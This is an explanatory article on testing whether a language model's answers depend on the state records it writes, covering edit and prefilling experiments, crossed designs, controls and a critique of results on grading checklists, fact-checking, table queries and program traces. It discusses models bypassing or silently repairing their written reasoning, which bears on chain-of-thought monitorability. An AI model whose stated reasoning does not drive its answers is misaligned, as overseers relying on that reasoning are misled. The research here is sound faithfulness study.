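# Testing whether a language model's later reasoning depends on the state it has written down

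## How editing a written state shows whether it is used

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On problems with several steps, developers often have the model write out intermediate results before it answers. Sometimes these results take a fixed form, such as a checklist, a table, a JSON object (a set of named fields and their values), or the values of a program's variables after each line. A *state record* is structured text of this kind, in which a model writes the current values of a problem.

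People want to use a model's state record to understand how it reached its answer, and also to steer it. For example, a doctor might correct one line of a diagnostic checklist and expect the diagnosis to reflect the correction. Both uses assume that the model's later steps depend on the written values. Researchers can test this by changing an entry partway through, letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer changes to match. They have done so mostly in 2025 and 2026, and mostly with small and mid-sized open-weight models.

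### What the later steps can draw on

To produce each new token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every position in the text. An operation called attention lets the computation at one position use activations from earlier positions. The last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

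When the model writes its answer, it can use the original input, the record and the activations at all of those positions. Suppose A has 8 coins and B has 2. A gives B 3 coins, and the model writes the state as `{"A":5,"B":5}`. A then gives B 1 more, and the model correctly answers that B has 6. It may have added 1 to the 5 in the record, or it may have gone back to the input and added 2, 3 and 1. The activations may also have held a 5 for B since the sentence about the first gift, before the model wrote the record, and the answer may have come from there. The text is identical in all three cases, so a correct record followed by a correct answer is poor evidence that the answer came from the record. The experiments in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) start from this point.

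A model can do only so much without writing, because information within a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it back as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove a quantitative version for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. On some tasks, replacing the written steps with text that does not depend on them lowers accuracy to what a computation of fixed depth could reach, however the model was trained. In their experiments, small transformers learned to multiply sequences of 8 to 128 group elements, a task much like tracking the order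 of objects through a series of reshuffles. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased what they had written. For open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, erasure lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two collections of competition mathematics.

The coin problem is far from that limit. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write steps down and merely tending to, and they expect fewer tasks to require writing as models come to do more in their activations. Another limitation of erasure is that it removes every entry at once, so it can show that the model needed some of the text but not that it used the 5.

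### Scratchpads and inserted mistakes

The state record goes back to *Show Your Work* (2021), in which Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate steps into a scratchpad. For program execution, the scratchpad was a trace that listed each executed line of code, followed by the values of the local variables as a JSON dictionary. On simple synthetic Python programs, a fine-tuned model of about 137 billion parameters got 41.5% of outputs right with the trace and 20% without it. Nye and colleagues reasoned that the model could refer back to the stored state through attention instead of keeping all of it in activations. A recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the scratchpad as a workspace whose stored results later steps reuse. This account is plausible, but the gain in accuracy shows only that writing the trace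 helps, not whether the model looks up any particular value.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced deliberate corruption of written reasoning. In one of the paper's tests, a language model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, the model under test continued from there, and the experimenters counted how often the final answer stayed the same. Sensitivity to the mistakes varied widely by task. On a scale where 0 means that the mistakes never changed the answer, algebra word problems scored 0.52 and easy science questions 0.07.

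This count doesn't measure whether the answer changed to the one the edit implies. In the paper's example, the model has to find 24% of 30%, and the inserted mistake changes 24% to 20%. The continued reasoning reaches 6%, which isn't one of the options, and the model picks 4.67%. This counts as a changed answer, but for most sentences of ordinary prose, nobody can say in advance what the answer should change to after an edit.

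### The edit procedure

With a state record, an experimenter can work out the consequence of a change exactly. The test then runs as follows.

1. Give the model the problem and let it write the record.
2. Change one entry of the record, leaving the original input as it was. This change is the *edit*.
3. Place the edited record at the start of the model's own reply, so that the model continues from it as if it had written it. This is *prefilling*.
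4. Let the model continue until it gives an answer.
5. Apply the rules of the task to the edited record. The result is the *implied answer*.
6. Compare the model's answer with the implied answer and with the answer to the original problem.

In an example from Somov and colleagues, a model graded a chemistry student's answer by marking eight checklist items true or false, where the grade is the number of items marked true. The model marked seven as true. The experimenters switched one of the seven to false and prefilled the checklist up to the words "Final grade", so the model only had to write the number. It wrote 6, the number of items still marked true.

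Prefilling makes the model process the edited text from scratch, so the activations from the old entry are gone. The activations at the input positions do not change, because they depend only on text that precedes the edit. If the model worked out a value while processing the input, those activations still contain it.

Next, we change B from 5 to 9 in the coin record and leave A at 5. One more coin then goes from A to B, and the model's answer falls into one of four classes.

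| Answer for B | Class | How the model could arrive at it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | following | takes the 9 from the record and adds 1 |
| 6 | bypass | reaches the right number without the edited entry |
| 9 | copying | repeats the edited entry and leaves out the last gift |
| anything else | error | no route that the experimenter can identify |

An output of 10 is good evidence that the model depends on the entry. If the program always picks the most probable token, the edit must have caused the change from 6 to 10, because only the entry differs between the two runs. With random sampling, an experimenter needs many runs of each version. An output of 9 also depends on the entry, but the model is copying the number instead of treating it as a state to update.

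An answer of 6 is harder to interpret. The model may have recomputed everything from B's original 2 coins, or used a 5 held in its activations. It may also have taken A's unedited 5 from the record, subtracted 1, and subtracted the remaining 4 from the ten coins in the problem. This last route uses the record, but not the entry that the experimenter changed. All three routes count as bypass. If the model returns to 6 without saying that it found an error, the result is a *silent repair*. Whether a repair should count against the model is a separate question.

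### Choosing the edit

The edited value is set to 9 so that different behaviors give different answers. If the edited value is *v*, following gives *v* + 1, copying gives *v*, and bypass gives 6 regardless of *v*. If *v* were 6, a model that repeats the entry and a model that ignores it would both answer 6. If *v* were 2, a model could answer 3 either by following the edit or by forgetting the first gift and adding 1 to the 2 coins that B had at the start.

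Questions with few possible answers are even worse. "Has B more coins than A?" is true both before the edit (6 against 4) and after it (10 against 4), so the answer can't show whether the model used the edited state. Even when an edit does flip a yes-or-no answer, errors can't be counted separately, because any mistake still produces one of the two answers. A model that guessed at random would appear to follow the edit half the time. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a similar precaution in an experiment that edits activations instead of text. One of its measures uses only items on which the two moves being compared lead to different results.

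A possible objection to the edited coin record is that it is visibly wrong: 5 and 9 make 14, but the problem contains only ten coins. Also changing A to 1 would restore the total. But a model that updates A to 0 and subtracts from ten would then answer 10 as well, so the experimenter could not distinguish this bypass route from following the edited record. No edit here is perfect, so it seems better to know which routes a given edit distinguishes than to look for one that distinguishes them all.

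The change from 5 to 9 is a *counterfactual edit*, which replaces a correct entry with one that implies a different answer. A *correction edit* replaces a wrong entry with the correct one. If the model had wrongly written 4 for B, the experimenter would change it to 5. Correction edits are closer to what a doctor or a teacher would want to do, but they make weaker tests. A model that follows the corrected entry will answer 6, but so will a model that ignores it and successfully recomputes the answer from the input. The only reason to credit the edit is that a model that got B wrong the first time might well have got it wrong again without help.

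Counterfactual edits have their own drawback because they start from records the model got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of a closely related filter, which keeps only the problems the model answered correctly before the edit. They changed one value in an arithmetic problem made of dependent steps, had an exact solver recompute the rest, and checked whether the model gave the solver's new answer. On 1,000 problems, GLM-5.3's rate of following the edit was 7.4 percentage points higher among the problems it had answered correctly than among all of them. All four model deployments tested showed a gap in the same direction.

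The size of the gap follows from the definition of an average. Let *C* be 1 when the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be 1 when the model followed the edit and 0 otherwise. The rate of following among correct cases is E[*FC*]/E[*C*], and the rate among all cases is E[*F*]. Subtracting one from the other gives

Cov(*F*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1),

so the filter inflates the rate whenever the problems that a model gets right are also the ones on which it follows edits. Problem length is part of the reason. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3, and Pan and Pan leave the rest unattributed. A following rate from counterfactual edits is therefore a rate for problems that the model can already handle, and one should not read it as a rate for problems in general.

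### Crossing the input with the record

The procedure so far changes only the record, while the *crossed design* also changes the input. If B starts with 6 coins instead of 2, B has 9 after the first gift. The correct record for this altered input is therefore `{"A":5,"B":9}`, the same text that the edit produced. We can then pair each input with each record.

| | Record has B at 5 | Record has B at 9 |
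|---|---|---|
| **B starts with 2** | input and record both imply 6 | input implies 6, record implies 10 |
| **B starts with 6** | input implies 10, record implies 6 | input and record both imply 10 |

Comparing the two cells in a row measures the effect of the record with the input held fixed, and comparing the two cells in a column measures the effect of the input with the record held fixed. If the answers depend on the record alone, both rows read 6, 10 from left to right. If they depend on the input alone, both columns read 6, 10 from top to bottom. The ordinary edit test uses only the top row. The bottom row adds a check on accidental effects, such as a model's leaning towards the number 6. In the two cells where the input and record conflict, that leaning would make the model seem to bypass the record once and follow it once, so averaging the two cells cancels it out.

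Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons on written reasoning in prose in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math word problems, replacing the numbers in the reasoning with random ones cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while rewording the instructions did not change it. When the model added long numbers, its answers depended little on the written steps. Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference, but rewording the instructions lowered it to 53.2%, and adding a hint at a wrong answer lowered it to 22.8%. A later paper, *Correlation or Causation* (2025), extends the method to reasoning models by treating their long preliminary thinking as another variable.

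Bao and colleagues' experiment falls short of a full crossed test in two ways. They changed the wording around each problem but not the problem's numbers, and they scored only accuracy. Accuracy fell to 1.8%, which shows that the corrupted numbers did damage, but not that the new answers were the ones those numbers imply.

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, took questions that require facts from two passages and made a second version of the passages, replacing the answer throughout with another of the same type, such as a different birthplace. They had models write reasoning from each version, then tested all four combinations of passages and reasoning. When gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, continued from prefilled reasoning that conflicted with the passages, it gave the passages' answer in 24.0% of cases on the question set HotpotQA. When the researchers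 quoted the same reasoning in a new request and put the passages after it, the model gave the passages' answer in 78.0% of cases.

Deleting the reasoning is a poor substitute for introducing a conflict. Removing it altogether lowered the same model's accuracy by 4.7 points under either arrangement, so a deletion test would have found no difference between them. A test that uses edited records should specify whether the record is prefilled. The order of the material explained most of the gap in two of the three models that Li and colleagues compared, and the rate at which a model follows a prefilled record may differ from the rate when a user pastes the same record into a fresh message.

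### Two controls

A model that answers 6 after the edit may be bypassing the record, or it may be bad at working from records. The *record-only control* helps to tell these apart. The model receives the edited record, the rules and the last gift, but not the starting numbers, so it cannot recompute 6. If it answers 10 here but 6 when the input is present, it can carry out the last step, and the input changed its answer. If it fails here too, the main test was partly measuring difficulty with the format or the arithmetic.

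Success on the record-only control shows that the record suffices for the answer, but it is not evidence that the model relies on the record. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes sufficiency from whether the model needs the written steps when it also has the input. Its method separates the direct route from input to answer from the route through the written steps, using attention masks that block the computation at some positions from taking in others. A mask that hides the input only from the answer is a less strict control than deleting the input, because the activations at the record's positions were computed with the input available and can carry traces of it.

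The other control is the *answer-preserving edit*, a change to the record that, by the task's rules, should not change the answer. In the coin problem, one could swap the order of the two fields or change A from 5 to 7. Neither affects how many coins B ends up with, so the answer should still be 6. If the answer changes, the model is reacting to the presence of an edit, whatever its content, and some of the answers that seem to follow a counterfactual edit may have the same cause. Pan and Pan include such placebo edits in all three of their task families.

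Correcting for the effect of a sham edit can make a large difference. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested edits to internal state in a task about the locations of objects. The real edit moved replies towards the inserted state in 28 to 59% of questions, while a sham edit did so in 13 to 39%. Reporting only the first range would considerably overstate the effect of the edit's content.

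### Why tables and fields suit the test better than prose

An entry in a record is easy to locate. The number of coins B has is stored in one field, so changing that field changes the recorded value completely. In prose, the same value may appear as "5", as "five coins" and again in a later sum. Editing one mention leaves the others in place, so a model that returns to the old value may simply have copied it from one of those.

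The wording of prose, as well as its content, can affect what the model writes next. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. The models recovered from most alterations, including false statements and unrelated text, often after writing an expression of doubt such as "wait". Yet paraphrasing, which was supposed to be harmless, removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. An experimenter who rewrites a sentence to insert a wrong value may therefore also change its tone, and be unable to tell how much each change contributed to the effect. This is much less likely when the edit only changes a 5 to a 9 in a JSON field.

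Reasoning in prose also tends to end by stating its conclusion. Li and colleagues kept only reasoning that named its own answer, and in the two Qwen3 models they tested with the last line alone, accuracy stayed within 2 points of that with the full text. When a model agrees with such reasoning, an experimenter can't tell whether it followed the steps or copied the answer. A state record can avoid this problem by stopping one step before the end, as in the coin problem, where the number 10 doesn't appear until the model computes it.

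The main advantage of editing a written state is that the consequences of each edit can be computed. Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which a fixed rule leads from the record to the answer, so every edit implies exactly one answer and nobody has to judge whether a response is reasonable. Lanham and colleagues, by comparison, estimated that at least 80% of their inserted mistakes were plausible mistakes, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have been proper mistakes.

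The method suits only a narrow range of tasks, because few real documents come with a rule that turns every entry into a verdict. Somov and colleagues also note that many real-world datasets lack the reference records that such edits require. The method also needs full control over the text the model continues from. Most closed commercial models do not allow this, which is a large part of why the evidence comes from open models.

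## Edited checklists and table queries: do the answers follow?

Somov and colleagues ran the edit test on twelve open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They studied *schema-guided reasoning*, in which a developer makes the model fill in a fixed structure before it decides anything. In three of their tasks the record is a grading checklist, a fact-checking checklist or a table query, and a fourth uses program traces. They conclude that models mostly agree with their own records but often fail to update their answers when someone edits those records. Of the three tasks covered in this section, the results clearly support this conclusion only for fact-checking, and only in about half of the models.

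Each model first writes a record and an answer, and the experimenters compare the record with a reference. If the record matches the reference, they make a counterfactual edit, such as switching one entry. If it doesn't, they make a correction edit, replacing the whole record with the reference. They then prefill the edited record, and the model writes only the answer. Decoding is deterministic, and the standard prompt doesn't warn the model that the record may have been edited.

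### Counting marks on a chemistry rubric

The grading task comes from RiceChem, a dataset of 1,264 student answers to four exam questions in a college chemistry course, which Sonkar, Ni and colleagues (2024) described in *Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset*. Teaching assistants had marked the answers against 27 rubric items, each worth its own number of points. Somov and colleagues simplified the grade to the number of items marked True. An edit changes one or more of the marks, and the implied answer is the new number of True marks.

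The example in which one switched mark lowered the grade from 7 to 6 comes from a question about why each further electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom, and why the fifth takes so much more than the fourth. The original checklist from Alibaba's Qwen-3 8B agreed with the reference. The experimenters switched the item "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy" to False.

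The choice of item was a little unlucky because the eighth item gives credit for a *partial* explanation of the same relationship, and the instructions forbid marking both True. A grader who withdraws full credit might well give partial credit instead, which brings the total back to 7. If the model had answered 7, that answer would not have shown whether it had ignored the edit or sensibly repaired the checklist. Switching the item on electron repulsion instead would have avoided this problem.

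The answer of 6 is good evidence that the model counted the marks it was shown. It is weaker evidence that the model did so in the first run, where it may have settled on a grade of 7 before marking anything. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) points out more generally that a changed answer may only mean that the model re-read its transcript.

The correction example uses another student's answer to the same question. Qwen-3 8B gave a grade of 6, while the reference checklist has two True entries. With the reference checklist prefilled, the model wrote 2. Somov and colleagues say the model's own checklist supports a 6, but the printed version has four True entries. The model's first grade therefore did not match its own checklist, and the grade and checklist matched only after the correction switched two entries to False. The measure that Somov and colleagues rely on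 most does not cover cases like this.

### Verdicts from yes-or-no questions

For fact-checking, Somov and colleagues used AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) built it by having annotators break each claim into questions, about 2.6 on average, and answer them with evidence from the web. In Somov and colleagues' version, the model sees the claim, the questions and an explanation for each question. The record lists True (yes) or False (no) for each question, and the answer is either Supported or Refuted. An edit changes the truth values, and a fixed function computes the implied verdict from the new list.

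That function is much less natural than counting. In the original data, a person judges the verdict from the questions and answers, and may add some common sense. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give the example of a claim that half of some group had been vaccinated by February 1, with evidence that 33% had been by January 31. An annotator may reason that the rate is unlikely to have jumped so far in a day. Only 17% of the original answers were yes or no. The original data also has four verdicts, including one for insufficient evidence and one for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, while the edit test keeps two.

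The function takes only the truth values as its argument. If the same function is used for every claim, it can't account for whether a yes to a particular question supports the claim or counts against it. The AVeriTeC instructions tell the model to base its verdict on the checklist but don't state the function, so the model has to infer it from a few worked examples. A model could therefore read an edited checklist carefully and still fail the test because it weighs the answers differently from the function. The RiceChem instructions, by contrast, state the counting rule.

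### Running a query without a computer

The table task uses TabFact (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of about 118,000 statements that crowd workers wrote on 16,000 Wikipedia tables. Each statement is either true or false according to its table. The dataset does not include queries, so Somov and colleagues have the model translate the statement into a query in a small formal language and then state what the query returns. They edit the query, and a program runs the edited query on the table to get the implied answer.

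One of the tables that Chen and colleagues print lists five congressional races in California, in which four incumbents won re-election. For the statement that four incumbents won re-election, a suitable query would be

`eq{count{filter_eq{all_rows; Result; re-elected}}; 4}=True`

This query counts the rows whose result is "re-elected" and compares the count with 4. It returns True, but would return False if an experimenter changed the 4 to a 3. The model has to work out the answer by reading the table, without a program to run the query.

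Every query must end in "=True" or "=False", which is a weakness because a model can repeat that last word as its answer. Repeating it can look like following if the edit changes the last word, but it looks like bypass if the edit changes only the 4 and leaves "=True" in place. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-3B on 300 matched grade-school math problems and found that deleting only the line that stated the final answer made the model about 19 times less sensitive to corruption at the end of the text. Garcia tested prose solutions, not queries, but the same caution applies.

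### Consistency before and after the edit

Write *C* for the function that turns a record into its implied answer. Somov and colleagues compute these measures over all the items in a task:

- **F_ID** is the share of items on which the model's first answer equals *C* of the record it wrote itself.
- **F_OOD** is the share on which its answer after the edit equals *C* of the edited record.
- **F_Strong** is the share on which both are true.

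The subscripts ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, because a model's own record is typical of what it writes and an edited one may not be. F_OOD is the rate at which answers follow the edited record, pooled over counterfactual and correction edits. The main measure of unfaithfulness is the gap, F_ID minus F_Strong.

The table gives results under the standard prompt for some of the small and large models. The last column, F_OOD minus F_Strong, is the share of items on which the model was inconsistent before the edit and consistent after it. This is not one of the paper's measures.

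| Task | Model | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| RiceChem | Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| RiceChem | Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| RiceChem | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| RiceChem | Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| AVeriTeC | Falcon-3 3B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
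| AVeriTeC | Qwen-3 8B | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| AVeriTeC | Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| AVeriTeC | Llama-3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| AVeriTeC | Qwen3-235B | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| TabFact | Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| TabFact | Qwen-3 8B | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| TabFact | Qwen3-235B | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

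### The gap is positive even when following doesn't fall

F_Strong requires two successes and F_ID only one, so the gap can't be negative. It equals the share of items the model passes before the edit and fails after it. Items the model fails before the edit and passes after it, like the printed correction example, don't count toward the gap.

Editing the checklist didn't make Qwen-3 32B less consistent overall on RiceChem, although the gap of 0.10 looks like evidence that the edit breaks the link between checklist and grade. The model's grade matched the checklist on 85% of items before the edit and 86% after it. The grade stopped matching on 10% of items and started matching on 11%.

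A gap can arise even if the model never bypasses the checklist. Suppose a model always works from the checklist but counts correctly only 85% of the time, and its errors before and after the edit are independent. Then F_ID and F_OOD are both 0.85, F_Strong is 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72, and the gap is 0.13, which is larger than the gap for Qwen-3 32B. In general, a model that succeeds with probability *p* each time has a gap of *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5. A model with middling arithmetic therefore scores worse on this measure than one that nearly always fails, whose gap is close to zero. Gemma-2 2B has the smallest gap in the table above, on TabFact, because it was almost never consistent to begin with.

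The difference between F_ID and F_OOD, which equals the gap minus the gained share, is a better measure of the edit's effect. Averaged over all twelve models, the gap on RiceChem is 0.18, but consistency falls by only 0.06. On AVeriTeC the gap is 0.24 and consistency falls by 0.15.

Even this difference is imperfect, because the two runs differ in more than the edit. In the unedited run, the model has to produce the whole record and the answer in the right format, whereas in the edited run the format is already in place and the model only has to add a number or a word. This probably makes F_OOD look better relative to F_ID than it should. A cleaner baseline would prefill the model's own unchanged record and ask for the answer again.

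### Where following really drops

On RiceChem, consistency falls by 0.18 to 0.22 for Qwen-3 1.7B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B. Qwen-3 4B counts its own marks correctly on 92% of items, so its fall to 74% is hard to explain by arithmetic errors alone. Consistency falls by no more than 0.07 for any of the other nine models, and it rises by 0.07 or 0.08 for two of them (Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 70B).

The silicon question has up to nine possible grades, so a model can't follow 77% or 86% of edits by guessing. RiceChem is therefore mostly a positive result for the better models, whose grades usually change to match the edited checklist. However, a wrong checklist can contain the right number of True entries. Correcting it then leaves the implied grade the same, so a model that ignores the correction still gets credit for following it.

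On AVeriTeC, consistency drops substantially for six of the twelve models. It falls by 0.20 for Llama-3.1 8B, by 0.22 for Gemma-2 2B, and by 0.25 to 0.33 for the Qwen-3 models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Qwen-3 32B became inconsistent on 41% of the claims where it had been consistent before the edit, and the 10% of items it gained fall far short of offsetting this. Falcon-3 3B shows no drop, and the other five models drop by 0.07 or less. Larger models don't seem to do better here, since several of the smallest follow these edits better than the largest Qwen.

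Bypass could explain some of the drop. The explanations that accompany the questions stay in the prompt, so a model can still infer the verdict from them, whatever the checklist now contains. In the first run, the checklist and the verdict would agree even if neither depended on the other, because both would reflect that evidence. But a model that doesn't know the exact function, and weighs one changed answer against two unchanged ones, would produce a similar drop. A record-only control, with the explanations removed, would help distinguish these two causes. When Somov and colleagues let a tool compute the verdict instead, nearly all of the gap disappeared, which fits either cause.

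The result for Qwen3-235B needs more caution than the others. Its F_ID on AVeriTeC is 0.45, and its accuracy falls to 0.04 and 0.00 under two more forceful versions of the prompt. Random guessing would score about 0.5, since there are only two possible verdicts. Given its record on the other tasks, the model is unlikely to have misjudged nearly every claim, so most of these failures are probably missing or malformed answers. The same problem may explain part of its low score under the standard prompt.

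On TabFact, F_OOD usually exceeds F_ID, so there is no drop to explain. The most likely reason is that the models often write queries that don't run. Qwen-3 8B agrees with its own query on 28% of items, well below what guessing True or False would give if all the queries worked. A correction edit replaces a broken query with a working one, which gives the model a fair chance of stating the right result even if it can't follow the query. Qwen-3 8B's F_OOD of 0.49 is about what guessing would produce. Qwen3-235B's 0.77 is well above that, though some of the excess may come from repeating the last word of the query. TabFact is therefore a poor source of evidence about bypass, because it mostly measures whether a model can write a valid query and then work out what it returns.

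### Corrections fail more often than deliberate errors

Somov and colleagues also found that models follow counterfactual edits more often than correction edits. It's generally easier to mislead a model by altering a correct record than to help it by repairing a wrong one, so a teacher or doctor who fixes one line of a checklist may find that the model's answer doesn't change to match.

It is also somewhat surprising. Since a model can pass a correction edit even while ignoring it, corrections should score higher, all else equal.

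All else isn't equal, though, because no item gets both types of edit. A model receives a counterfactual edit only if its whole record matched the reference, and a correction only if it didn't. The items it got wrong are likely to be harder, and Pan and Pan found that selecting for correct answers raises the rate of following in their arithmetic problems. The model has also already misread the input on those items, so the input may keep leading it to the wrong answer. And a correction can change several entries at once, while the printed counterfactual edit changes one. To test whether models are less likely to follow an edit because it is a correction, an experimenter could make two versions of each wrong record, one with the error fixed and one with a further error added in the same number of entries. Comparing the two on the same items would remove most of these differences.

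The selection also affects the comparison between tasks, since the mix of edits depends on how often a model gets the record right. On RiceChem, Qwen-3 4B gave the right grade for 33% of answers, and its grade disagreed with its own checklist on 8%. A fully correct checklist leads to the right grade unless the model miscounts, so at most 41% of its checklists were correct, and at least 59% of the edits were corrections. If models do follow corrections less readily, the high rates of following on RiceChem are more impressive.

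### How the models do with no record

Anyone who hopes to steer a model through a checklist should also want to know whether the checklist helps the model. Somov and colleagues measured the accuracy of eleven of the models without any record.

| Task | Mean accuracy without a record | Mean accuracy with a record |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| TabFact | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.82 | 0.61 |

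On AVeriTeC, filling in the checklist made ten of the eleven models less accurate and didn't change the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B. Most of these models can already judge a claim well from the explanations without using the checklist, which may be why following drops. On RiceChem they grade badly with or without the checklist, so they have no comparably good shortcut. Somov and colleagues note that accuracy and following don't go together across the tasks. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from the shortcut, because there are so few tasks and the rule was stated in one case but left to worked examples in the other.

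The accuracies are also less reliable than the averages suggest. Chen and colleagues kept the true and false statements in TabFact's test set roughly balanced, so guessing would score about 0.5. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 0.11 without a record, which is far too low for a model that returns a readable answer every time. Among the larger models, Qwen-3 32B rose from 0.28 without a query to 0.73 with one, while Falcon-3 7B fell from 0.86 to 0.56. Formatting probably explains much of Qwen-3 32B's gain.

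An earlier version of the paper, with eight of the twelve models, points the same way, but some of its numbers differ. Between the earlier version and the later one, the eight models' average score on AVeriTeC with the checklist fell from 0.84 to 0.58, and Llama-3.2 3B's score on TabFact fell from 0.57 to 0.00. Average F_Strong rose from 0.27 to 0.48 on AVeriTeC and stayed at 0.34 on RiceChem. Some detail of the prompts, the data or the scoring must have changed between the versions, and the AVeriTeC results are evidently sensitive to it. The exact size of the drop on AVeriTeC and the finding that the checklist lowers accuracy may therefore not be reliable, though the RiceChem numbers look more so.

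### Why the front-door criterion doesn't help

Somov and colleagues describe their protocol in terms of causal inference, with the record as a *mediator*, a variable through which the input affects the answer. They appeal to the *front-door criterion*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1995, for support. It applies when researchers can observe but not intervene. In the standard example, nobody can assign people to smoke, and some hidden factor might cause both smoking and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and a few other conditions hold, researchers can still calculate smoking's effect on cancer from observed frequencies.

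For an input *X*, a record *M* and an answer *Y*, the front-door formula, as given in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026), is

P(*Y* = *y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ_m P(*m* | *x*) Σ_x′ P(*y* | *x*′, *m*) P(*x*′),

where do(*X* = *x*) means that someone sets the input to *x* instead of merely observing it. The formula is valid if *M* lies on every causal path from *X* to *Y*, if no unblocked common cause links *X* and *M*, and if *X* blocks every path by which a common cause could link *M* and *Y*. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the first of these conditions as complete mediation, meaning that *X* has no direct effect on *Y*.

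An experimenter who edits the record doesn't need the formula. Hidden common causes are a problem when *M* is only observed, but here the experimenter sets *M* and leaves the input alone, so comparing the answers before and after the edit gives the effect of the record directly. The formula estimates a different quantity, the total effect of the input on the answer, which an experimenter could measure by changing the input and running the model again.

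The more serious problem is that the first condition, complete mediation, is what the test is trying to establish. It is false whenever a model bypasses its record, and the formula can then be badly wrong. Suppose the evidence favors half of all claims and goes against the rest, and a one-line checklist agrees with the evidence nine times out of ten. The model ignores the checklist and always takes its verdict from the evidence, so changing the evidence from unfavorable to favorable raises the probability of "Supported" from 0 to 1. But the formula's inner sum averages over both kinds of evidence and comes to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, whatever the checklist contains. The formula therefore gives ½ for both favorable and unfavorable evidence, so its estimate of the evidence's effect is zero.

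If the model followed the checklist instead, the formula would give 0.9 and 0.1, which is correct. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) includes other cases where the formula holds even though the criterion fails. In the fact-checking example, however, the formula is wrong if the model bypasses the checklist, so a researcher would need to know whether it does before trusting the number. Editing the checklist shows which is happening without using the formula, because the verdict changes if the model takes it from the checklist but not if the model takes it from the evidence.

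## A changed variable in a program trace

The fourth task that Somov and colleagues used has the most exact rule, the Python language itself. They took 788 short functions from the benchmark CRUXEval, each with an input. Acting as a Python interpreter, the model writes a trace that lists the local variables before each line runs, then gives the value that the function returns. The largest model they tested is the best at predicting these values, but it follows edits to its traces least often. Somov and colleagues call this inverse scaling, meaning that larger models are worse at following the edits. The largest model's result is hard to dismiss, but the evidence for a general trend is much weaker.

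### Changing a 4 to a 7

Their worked example is this function, called as `f(3)`:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

The correct trace has `x = 3` before the second line, and `x = 3` and `y = 4` before the third. The function returns 8. The experimenters change `y = 4` to `y = 7`, which makes the implied answer 7 × 2 = 14, and prefill the trace up to the words "Final Answer:". An answer of 14 counts as following, 8 as bypass and 7 as copying.

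The trace doesn't contain the last step, so to reach 14 the model has to take the 7 from the trace and the multiplication from the code. Even a model that follows every edit to the trace still has to use the code.

Somov and colleagues call this edit "Level 1", a change to a single value, and describe no other levels. The edit changes the last variable in the trace, and the model then writes only the return value. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would keep using the 7 in later lines of a trace or return to the 4. To test this, an experimenter would have to cut the trace off just after the edit and let the model write the rest.

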